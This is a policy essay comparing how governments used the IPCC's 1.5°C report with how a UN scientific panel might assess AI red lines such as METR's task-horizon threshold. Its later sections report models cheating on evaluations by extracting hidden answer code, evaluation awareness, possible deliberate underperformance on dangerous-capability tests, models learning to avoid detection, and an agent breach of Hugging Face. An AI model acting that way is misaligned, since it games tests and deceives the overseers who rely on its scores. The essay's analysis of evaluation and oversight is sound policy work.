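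The European Climate Law of 2021 commits the EU to net-zero emissions by 2050. According to its preamble, the report confirms that climate change "needs to be limited to" 1.5°C. The report contains no such statement. It found that risks are lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and the law's drafters presented this conditional finding as a scientific requirement. They could accurately have cited the Paris Agreement for the limit and the report for its consequences, and the law would have been the same.

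*Post-Paris policy relevance* (Hermansen, 2021), a study from the Norwegian climate research institute CICERO, compares the report's reception at three levels of policymaking. In the UN talks, attempts at formal acknowledgement of the report failed. EU policymakers used it to develop and legitimise the net-zero target and the European Green Deal, the bloc's programme for a low-carbon economy. In Norway, people used it both to defend and to attack the government's climate policy. The study concludes that the report was controversial internationally but highly relevant regionally and nationally, and that its relevance was indirect and depended on how other people and institutions used it.

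Someone who uses a report to "legitimise" a decision might have made the same decision without it. EU leaders had asked for a new long-term climate strategy in March 2018, half a year before the report came out, so the EU would have considered a stricter target anyway. The report probably made it easier to settle on net zero by 2050, but the evidence does not show that the EU would otherwise have chosen a weaker target.

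In November 2021, governments at the COP26 UN climate talks adopted the Glasgow Climate Pact. They resolved to pursue further efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C and recognised that impacts would be much lower than at 2°C. The pact also used the report's numbers, stating that the limit requires cutting global CO2 emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century. In Bonn, governments had failed to take note of a less complete version of this finding.

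The figures clearly come from the special report, since the panel's next volume on cutting emissions did not appear until 2022. The report's influence on the political will behind them is harder to judge, because by 2021 the United States had rejoined the Paris Agreement, the British hosts had made 1.5°C the theme of the conference, and there had been two more years of protests and heatwaves. The pact also states the finding more strongly than the report did. It presents cuts consistent with 1.5°C as cuts that 1.5°C requires, and it omits the range around the 45%.

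### Two advisory opinions

Small island states then brought the limit before an international court. In 2022 a commission some of them had set up for the purpose asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what the law of the sea required of states on climate change. In May 2024 the tribunal found that greenhouse gases from human activity count as pollution of the marine environment, so states must take "all necessary measures" to prevent, reduce and control them.

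States must consider the best available science and the relevant international rules when deciding which measures are necessary, in particular the 1.5°C goal and the timeline of the pathways that would meet it. The tribunal drew on the IPCC's work for the science. A state that ignored the 1.5°C limit would find it difficult to argue that it had done everything necessary, although the tribunal did not make the limit a rule of the law of the sea. A state that has met its obligations under the Paris Agreement may still not have done everything necessary.

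The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, gave its opinion in July 2025 at the request of the General Assembly, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The Paris Agreement mentions both 2°C and 1.5°C, and the court considered 1.5°C the primary temperature goal because governments had agreed on it in later decisions, including the one from Glasgow. It also held that countries' pledges, taken together, must be capable of achieving that goal.

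The ICJ treated the panel's reports as the best available science on the causes and consequences of climate change, but it took the 1.5°C limit from what governments had agreed. The court thus separated the scientific assessment from the choice of a limit more carefully than the preamble to the European Climate Law does. The special report's greatest legal effect may have been indirect, because its findings helped governments strengthen their wording in Glasgow, and the court then relied on that wording.

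Both opinions interpret binding duties, and national judges and later tribunals are likely to follow the opinions, although they are not themselves binding as a judgment between two states is. The tribunal's opinion concerns the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has never joined. The ICJ's opinion reaches further because it also covers customary law, the unwritten rules that apply to every state. The court said the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate also applies to countries outside the climate treaties.

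### The politics of overshoot

Four months after the ICJ's opinion, governments at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, launched the "Belém Mission to 1.5", in which the countries presiding over successive conferences encourage others to strengthen and carry out their national plans. It adds no obligation to cut emissions. Earlier that month, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had concluded that the world would exceed 1.5°C at least temporarily, according to Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says*. In its closing statement, AOSIS still spoke of being "dangerously close" to overshoot and blamed "the actions of bigger countries", as quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *Small islands continue to eye 1.5 temperature goal* (2025).

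On 2 September 2026 UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, which treats exceeding 1.5°C as inevitable and examines ways to return below it. The best outcome still available is a peak of about 1.8°C, according to Common Dreams' *With Planet Set to Overshoot 1.5°C Threshold, Emissions Must Still Be Cut*. The New Indian Express' *How can the world limit warming beyond 1.5°C?* (2026) explains that UNEP also reserves the word "overshoot" for warming that later reverses, as opposed to warming that stays above 1.5°C and so misses the limit. Using the word therefore assumes a reversal that governments have yet to bring about.

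AOSIS replied the same day in *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), insisting that 1.5°C was not "an arbitrary goal" and citing the Paris Agreement and the ICJ's opinion. It asked governments to keep the overshoot as small as possible and return below 1.5°C as quickly as possible. It also wanted the next IPCC assessment to be ready in time for the 2028 global stocktake. In Katowice, AOSIS had used the special report to argue for staying within the limit. Nearly eight years later, with warming expected to pass the limit, it was urging countries not to abandon it, as critics of climate deadlines had worried they might.

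UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report*, which followed in October, found that the chance to hold warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot had been lost, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The figures in the Glasgow pact come from the special report's pathways with no or limited overshoot, which are therefore no longer achievable.

In the lowest pathway UNEP now considers, greenhouse gas emissions fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030 and by 45% by 2035. If countries carried out their pledges in full, emissions would fall by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. Warming in the lowest pathway peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, but only if people remove some 320 Gt of CO2 from the air and store it permanently. UNEP doubts this is achievable. The gap between pledges and current policies appears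 to have narrowed, largely because UNEP no longer counts the American pledge.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and was also withdrawing from the climate convention and the IPCC. According to the Hindustan Times article *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*, the country sent no delegation to COP31, which Türkiye hosted in Antalya that November. The conference ran two days over and was the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overarching decision.

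The final draft at COP31 reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that temperatures would exceed it in the coming years, as Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia had opposed naming fossil fuels, and the draft did not mention them. Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama and several small island states, including the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize, rejected the draft. As in Katowice, supporters of the limit turned down a text they considered too weak, this time because it left out the main cause of the warming, even though it included the goal they had fought for.

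Governments left COP31 without a new joint statement on 1.5°C, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports. The Paris Agreement and the Glasgow wording that the ICJ relied on still stand. Governments also failed to agree on what countries must do once warming passes the limit, and postponed those talks to COP32 in Addis Ababa in 2027.

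## Red lines for AI and the mandates of scientific panels

In the climate case, governments agreed on a limit and then asked a scientific panel about it. They could ask a panel on AI the same kind of question, but they would first have to choose something to ask about. The nearest equivalent of a warming limit in AI policy is a red line, meaning a use or behaviour of AI systems that governments declare must not occur, or a level of capability that they declare must not be passed. Researchers can measure how well a system finds weaknesses in software, for example, but people have to decide how much of that ability is too much.

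### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A prohibited use is something people may not do with an AI system, and the prohibition binds whoever deploys or operates the system. A ban on social scoring, for example, would forbid a city to decide who gets a flat by scoring residents on their conduct, even if it could buy software that did this well.

A prohibited behaviour is something the system must never do, whatever its user asks, so the duty to prevent it falls on the developer. For example, a system might have to refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, even when the user disguises the request. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer supporting the campaign for red lines, compares this duty with that of nuclear operators, who must show that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before they start a plant.

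The same worry can lead to either kind of rule. To deal with impersonation, a government could forbid people to use AI to pose as someone else, a rule that a fraudster would break by cloning someone's voice. It could instead require developers to build systems that never claim to be human, in which case a company would break the rule if users could get its chatbot to claim to be a person.

A capability threshold takes effect when a system becomes able to do something dangerous, before anyone has used it for that purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an association of AI developers, describes it as a capability at which a system may pose an unacceptable risk unless the developer takes countermeasures. Passing the threshold can trigger a duty, such as tightening security, or a halt to development. OpenAI says in its rules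 for its own models that if one reaches a critical level of skill in cyberattacks, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the main campaign for red lines.

The categories overlap. The Global Call lists self-replication under behaviours, but its wording would prohibit developing systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. A developer would cross that line by building a system that could copy itself, even if the system never did.

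The Frontier Model Forum also discusses risk thresholds, which would set a maximum level of risk instead of naming a capability. It says they are in principle a more direct basis for decisions, but are hard to use while nobody has the historical data to estimate the risk. Setting them would also require "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs", and the Forum wants many parties to take part. The Forum, which is the developers' own association, thus accepts that technical work cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, just as climate science could not settle what the climate convention meant by "dangerous".

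### Lines already in law

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest red lines that a legislature has enacted. It bans subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, some ways of sorting people by biometric data, and certain uses of real-time biometric identification. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. A panel could therefore assess a line already chosen in law, without waiting for a treaty.

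The Act also uses thresholds, as the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Computing power is a stand-in for capability that regulators can check more easily, but a model trained with less computing power may be just as capable.

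China comes close to prohibiting a type of AI behaviour. Companies that offer generative AI there must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. Governments can evidently use red lines to prohibit what they find politically unwelcome as well as what is dangerous.

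| Kind of line | Enacted | Proposed, or set by a company |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Social scoring (EU) | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control |
| Prohibited behaviour | Producing content the state prohibits (China) | Helping a user make a biological weapon |
| Capability threshold | Extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations (EU) | A halt at critical skill in cyberattacks (OpenAI) |

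Governments have agreed with one another on very few binding red lines for AI. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This red line between the two leading AI powers is only a political commitment. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it sets general duties to keep AI compatible with human rights and does not list banned practices.

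At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying thresholds that the most advanced AI systems should not pass without effective safeguards. Sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds for their own models, and four more joined later. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. The review describes thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks, systems that replicate on their own, and the automation of AI research.

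These company thresholds are the most detailed lines anyone has written for dangerous capabilities. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the civil-society groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect complain that the companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The groups want governments to turn the company thresholds into a common threshold that independent bodies verify, starting with recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

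### The Global Call and its deadline

Two of those groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the Global Call. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the annual session of the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science.

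AOSIS had campaigned for one specific limit, 1.5°C. The Global Call gives examples of possible red lines but endorses none, and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This makes the text easier to sign but leaves governments with nothing specific to accept or refuse.

The organisers report that the same six subjects came up independently at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. They see this as a sign that agreement is possible. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and agreeing on a subject is much easier than agreeing on where to set the limit.

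The organisers also suggested that the UN's new scientific panel on AI could publish a brief setting out the scientific consensus on "technically clear and verifiable red lines", and that governments could then endorse some of them. Scientists would thus act before governments, the reverse of the order in the climate case. A panel that drew up the list would come close to proposing the lines itself, which is awkward for a body mandated not to prescribe policy.

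Both co-chairs of that panel, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, signed the Global Call. Jean Jouzel, a former vice-chair of an IPCC working group, also signed. The co-chairs' signatures don't commit the panel to anything, because its members serve in a personal capacity. But a government that opposed red lines could easily use the signatures to dispute the panel's neutrality.

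### Geneva, July 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. IISD reports that Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities there, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. He warned that "an experiment is being run on our own societies", quoted in the United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

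The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they observed in their summary. Governments broadly agreed that AI holds promise if they weigh its benefits against its risks, that large gaps in computing power and skills persist, that human rights and children need protection, and that no country can govern AI alone. The four areas do not include red lines, and even the closest, the point about children, does not specify a practice to forbid.

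The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that some participants in the Geneva events called for prohibiting or suspending AI systems that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights. These participants also wanted the communities that AI affects to help decide where to draw the red lines.

The history of the talks helps explain the caution. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on an earlier UN agreement on digital technology. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, she recalled that developing countries had been suspicious of the word "safety". Some asked whether it was a way to deny them the technology, as they felt the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had done. She now sees more agreement on managing risks.

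### The declarations of autumn 2026

In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites recent cases of AI systems getting round the safeguards in their tests. It calls on UN members to explore setting up an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when systems pass defined capability thresholds.

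Twenty-two leaders endorsed the text at first, and more followed. It is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres welcomed it, but the United States and China did not join, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

France gathered six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, behind a "Paris Call" on 9 November. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The shutdown promise resembles one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately switch off. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI*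 (2026) points out that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power.

Two other declarations that month had narrower aims. The United States did sign one of them, the San Francisco Declaration, along with nine other countries. It commits them to protecting AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains, so it deals more with threats to AI than with the dangers AI poses. The Children First Declaration aims to protect minors from untested models, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).

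On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for a "Manchester accord" to keep AI under human control, which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. It is so far only a British proposal, according to *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Separate talks on an autonomous weapons treaty had also suffered a setback. With a month left before the Global Call's deadline, governments do not appear to have agreed on any new binding red line.

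### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August as resolution 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the IPCC, whose members are governments, the Panel consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

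Under the resolution, the Panel must assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Each year it must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is almost the IPCC's own wording. It may also produce thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The Assembly can reconsider the whole arrangement in the session that opens in September 2027.

The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, including autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear arms, two of the Global Call's examples. It therefore also excludes the one red line that the American and Chinese leaders have already agreed on. The Panel considers malicious uses of chemistry and biology outside its mandate, too, where they concern the military domain. It can still study what terrorists or other non-state groups might do with AI, although it says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions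 about the size of that risk.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's members had "full discretion" over the content. They present the report as a broad consensus, which does not require each member to endorse every point. They plan briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. They also promise to take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes and say they are ready for "new tasks as set by Member States".

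### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to support it at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The report reviews the science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but does not recommend policies. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

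More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final text. According to the organisers of the Global Call, the 2026 edition recognises red lines as an emerging concept in governance, which is much less than assessing what would follow from adopting a red line. Resolution 79/325, which bars the UN Panel from covering military subjects, does not apply to the report, though the report's focus on general-purpose AI leaves little room for dedicated weapons systems.

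### Who can ask, refuse and approve

| | IPCC | UN Panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can commission work | Member governments, in plenary | The General Assembly, while the Panel chooses its own briefs | The governments that support it |
| Who can refuse a request | Member governments | No explicit rule | Probably the chair and writers |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The Panel's members | The chair and writers |

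The General Assembly could copy paragraph 21 of the Paris decision by inviting the UN Panel to report on a specific red line by a set date. The Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, so a single opponent could not block the request, whereas a determined opponent can do so at the IPCC. But a majority could not make the United States or China take the Panel's answer seriously.

Governments could also work through the Global Dialogue. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of its next meeting, in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations among governments to agree on priority areas for international AI governance. If governments named a red line there, the Panel could take it up as an outcome of the Dialogue. A single government or a small coalition could write to the Panel and ask for a brief. The resolution does not specify whether the Panel would have to answer, but the Panel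 issues briefs as it deems necessary, so it can presumably decline.

Neither AI body needs governments to approve its wording. The resolution lets governments question the UN Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but not edit the report. Both bodies can therefore avoid a week-long approval session like the one in Incheon and publish faster. But governments find it easier to ignore a text they never approved, and the UN Panel's report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government.

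No government appears to have asked either body to assess a chosen red line. In September 2026, Guterres welcomed the first thematic brief issued by the UN Panel, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report that does not give the brief's subject. The leaders who signed the Call for Control that month wanted states to meet when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds, but had not chosen any for a panel to assess.

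## Whether a panel could assess the consequences of an AI red line

The IPCC could assess the 1.5°C limit because five conditions held, at least roughly. Scientists could measure the quantity governments had limited. They had two levels to compare, 1.5°C and 2°C, and evidence linking each to consequences such as the loss of coral reefs. They had models of how the world might stay within the limit. They also had access to the evidence, since most climate records and studies are open to researchers anywhere.

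A hypothetical request shows how far AI meets these conditions. Suppose governments agree that AI systems need extra safeguards, such as outside testing, monitoring and better protection against theft of the model, once they can do long tasks on their own. Some governments want the safeguards to apply from a "task horizon" of 8 hours and others from 16, so they ask the UN's scientific panel to compare the two thresholds. No government is known to have made such a request.

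### Measuring a task horizon

The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gives a system many tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long skilled people take to do it. Systems usually succeed at the short tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. It measures human working time, not how long the system runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

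The estimates are rough. In January METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 320 minutes, well under 8 hours, but the uncertainty range ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or just over 12 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the times for the rest, so the part of the scale that contains both hypothetical lines depends mostly on estimated times. When METR revised its tasks and testing software, its estimate for an unchanged model, OpenAI's GPT-5, rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

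Scoring rules can matter even more. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules for such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | Past 8 hours? | Past 16 hours? |
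|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (5–40) | Yes | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (13–11,400) | Yes | Yes |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Yes | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Whether the model has crossed the 16-hour line depends on the rule, and under the standard rule the uncertainty range includes both lines. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, changing the measure of past warming increased the 1.5°C carbon budget by about a third.

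The standard rule makes sense for measuring honest work, but it would be less suitable as a trigger for safeguards. Cheating lowers a system's measured horizon, so a less trustworthy system could go without the safeguards for longer.

A government opposed to the red line could reasonably object that nobody can measure what it limits. The IPCC handled a milder form of this problem by choosing a baseline and a measure of temperature and disclosing both. A panel could fix the tasks, the scoring rule and the required certainty, and also publish the results under other rules. Governments would then at least know which definition they were adopting.

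Even with a fixed definition, the horizon might not measure what governments care about. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's results suggest. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examine part of this gap in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reports on an updated set of tests that also covers work needing judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system with an 8-hour horizon on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore have a much shorter horizon on other tasks.

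### Two lines a few months apart

Sixteen hours is twice 8 hours, so the horizon takes one doubling time, *T*, to grow from one line to the other. In general, it takes *T* × log₂(*b*/*a*) to grow from *a* to *b*.

In January METR put the doubling time at 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of about 3.6 months from the November update, citing a report by the news site The Information. At the recent rates, AI would cross the two lines three to four months apart. At the 2018 report's warming rate of 0.2°C a decade, going from 1.5°C to 2°C would take 25 years.

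The best systems have probably passed both the 8-hour and 16-hour lines already. Faisal writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, then at 3.6 months per doubling the best systems passed 16 hours nearly five months before they reached 40, and 8 hours more than eight months before. If a panel reported once a year, systems could pass both lines between the time it received the question and the time it answered. The IPCC took 30 months from accepting its invitation to publishing its report. In 30 months at this rate, the horizon would grow more than 300-fold.

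Governments could allow for this by setting lines further apart. Going from a work week to a work year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. The panel can also work faster than the IPCC. In September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on the breach.

A gap of three or four months can still matter. Systems released during those months would need the safeguards under the 8-hour line but not under the 16-hour line. If such systems cause harm *h* a month without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent a share *e* of it, the stricter line avoids harm of about *h* × *e* for each month of the gap. The benefit would last longer for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw downloaded copies, and a model released without safeguards could go on causing harm for years. The panel could estimate the number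 of months fairly well, but *h* and *e* are much harder to estimate.

### From capability to harm

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that is one of the most careful attempts to find out what an AI capability lets people do. It tests a different capability from the task horizon, but it shows what evidence on consequences looks like and how hard it is to get.

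The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

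Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

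The result does not show that AI gives novices no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. There appears to be no comparable published trial of 2026 models, so a panel writing now would have to judge current systems by how their predecessors did more than a year ago.

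Even a large effect in the laboratory would not by itself show how likely an outbreak is. To estimate that likelihood, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents assumed that a future trial would find 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without.

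This has the form of a conditional finding: if a trial shows a fivefold effect, informed people roughly double their estimate of the risk. But the middle half of the original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Respondents had also expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure, and virologists expected 40%. The IPCC relied on expert judgment too, notably in its diagram of the reasons for concern, but its experts could start from observed damage to reefs and ice.

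More trials would help, and the METR post proposes running one about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. According to the post, finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and trials of how AI helps experts are likely to be much harder than trials with novices.

The nearest evidence for the task horizon comes from incidents. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the Hugging Face breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), separates what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as reassuring. A panel could describe incidents involving systems on either side of a line with the same care. But a handful of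 incidents would not show how much more often systems with a 16-hour horizon go wrong than systems with an 8-hour one.

### Staying within a line

AI capability has no equivalent of the IPCC's pathways or carbon budget. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes recent progress to new training techniques and to extra computing while a model works on its answer, so a cap on training compute alone, the obvious quantity to budget, would not keep the horizon at a chosen level.

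AI may also be speeding up its own development. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a METR investigation at Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The uncertainty range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed this acceleration.

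The hypothetical request requires less than a pathway, because its lines trigger safeguards instead of a halt. The panel would have to assess whether the safeguards would work and whether developers could have them ready in time, but not how to keep systems below 8 hours.

There is some evidence on how long safeguards take to build and whether they work. The filters that stop models from helping with weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, according to the METR post on the biology trial. If a developer started work only when a model reached 8 hours, its next model might pass 16 hours before the safeguards were ready. The UN panel describes developers' ability to prevent misuse of their closed models as "maximum but currently insufficient", and of open-weight models as "almost none". A panel could therefore already report that either line would achieve more for closed models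 than for open-weight ones, but not how much more.

### Evidence that developers hold

The UN panel reports that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Outside testers also work on the developers' terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

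The investigation at Anthropic gave METR deeper access, but the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. It also omits the analysis of what might slow progress. A panel could cite the conclusions, but outsiders still could not check them as they can check a published study of coral bleaching.

Test results can also be less reliable because some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The UN panel warns that such a model could deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous capabilities, either because someone instructed it to or of its own accord. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks a capability or that it held back. Good behaviour is ambiguous too. METR found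 it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and wrote that it might worry more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

These problems are more a reason to improve access than a reason to forgo assessment. The UN panel compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess by set standards. A government could require similar access before companies sell AI systems in its market, and the panel could then assess the results. Until then, the panel could list the evidence that companies have withheld and lower its stated confidence accordingly.

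Waiting for good evidence also has a downside. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act on it. A panel can't resolve that dilemma, because how long to wait depends on how much risk governments will accept.

### Assessing a ban on a use

A ban on a use is much easier to assess than a capability threshold. For the EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, for instance, a panel would compare two cases, with and without the ban, rather than points on a continuous scale. It could assess how common the practice is in each case, how well the ban is enforced and what legitimate uses it prevents.

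An assessment of prevalence could start from existing figures. The UN panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025.

A panel could estimate the effect of a ban by comparing changes over time in countries with and without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cases fall from 100 to 70 per 100,000 children where a ban applies, and from 100 to 90 elsewhere. If the two groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, the ban prevented about 20 cases per 100,000. The before-and-after figure of 30 would overstate the ban's effect.

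The main difficulty is that recorded cases can differ from actual cases. A new ban may encourage victims to come forward and police to look harder, so the number of recorded cases can rise while the practice declines. Surveying people directly would help to distinguish changes in reporting from changes in the practice. Enforcement also has limits, since offenders can adapt open models on their own computers. A panel could report separately on mainstream apps, where a ban should have more effect.

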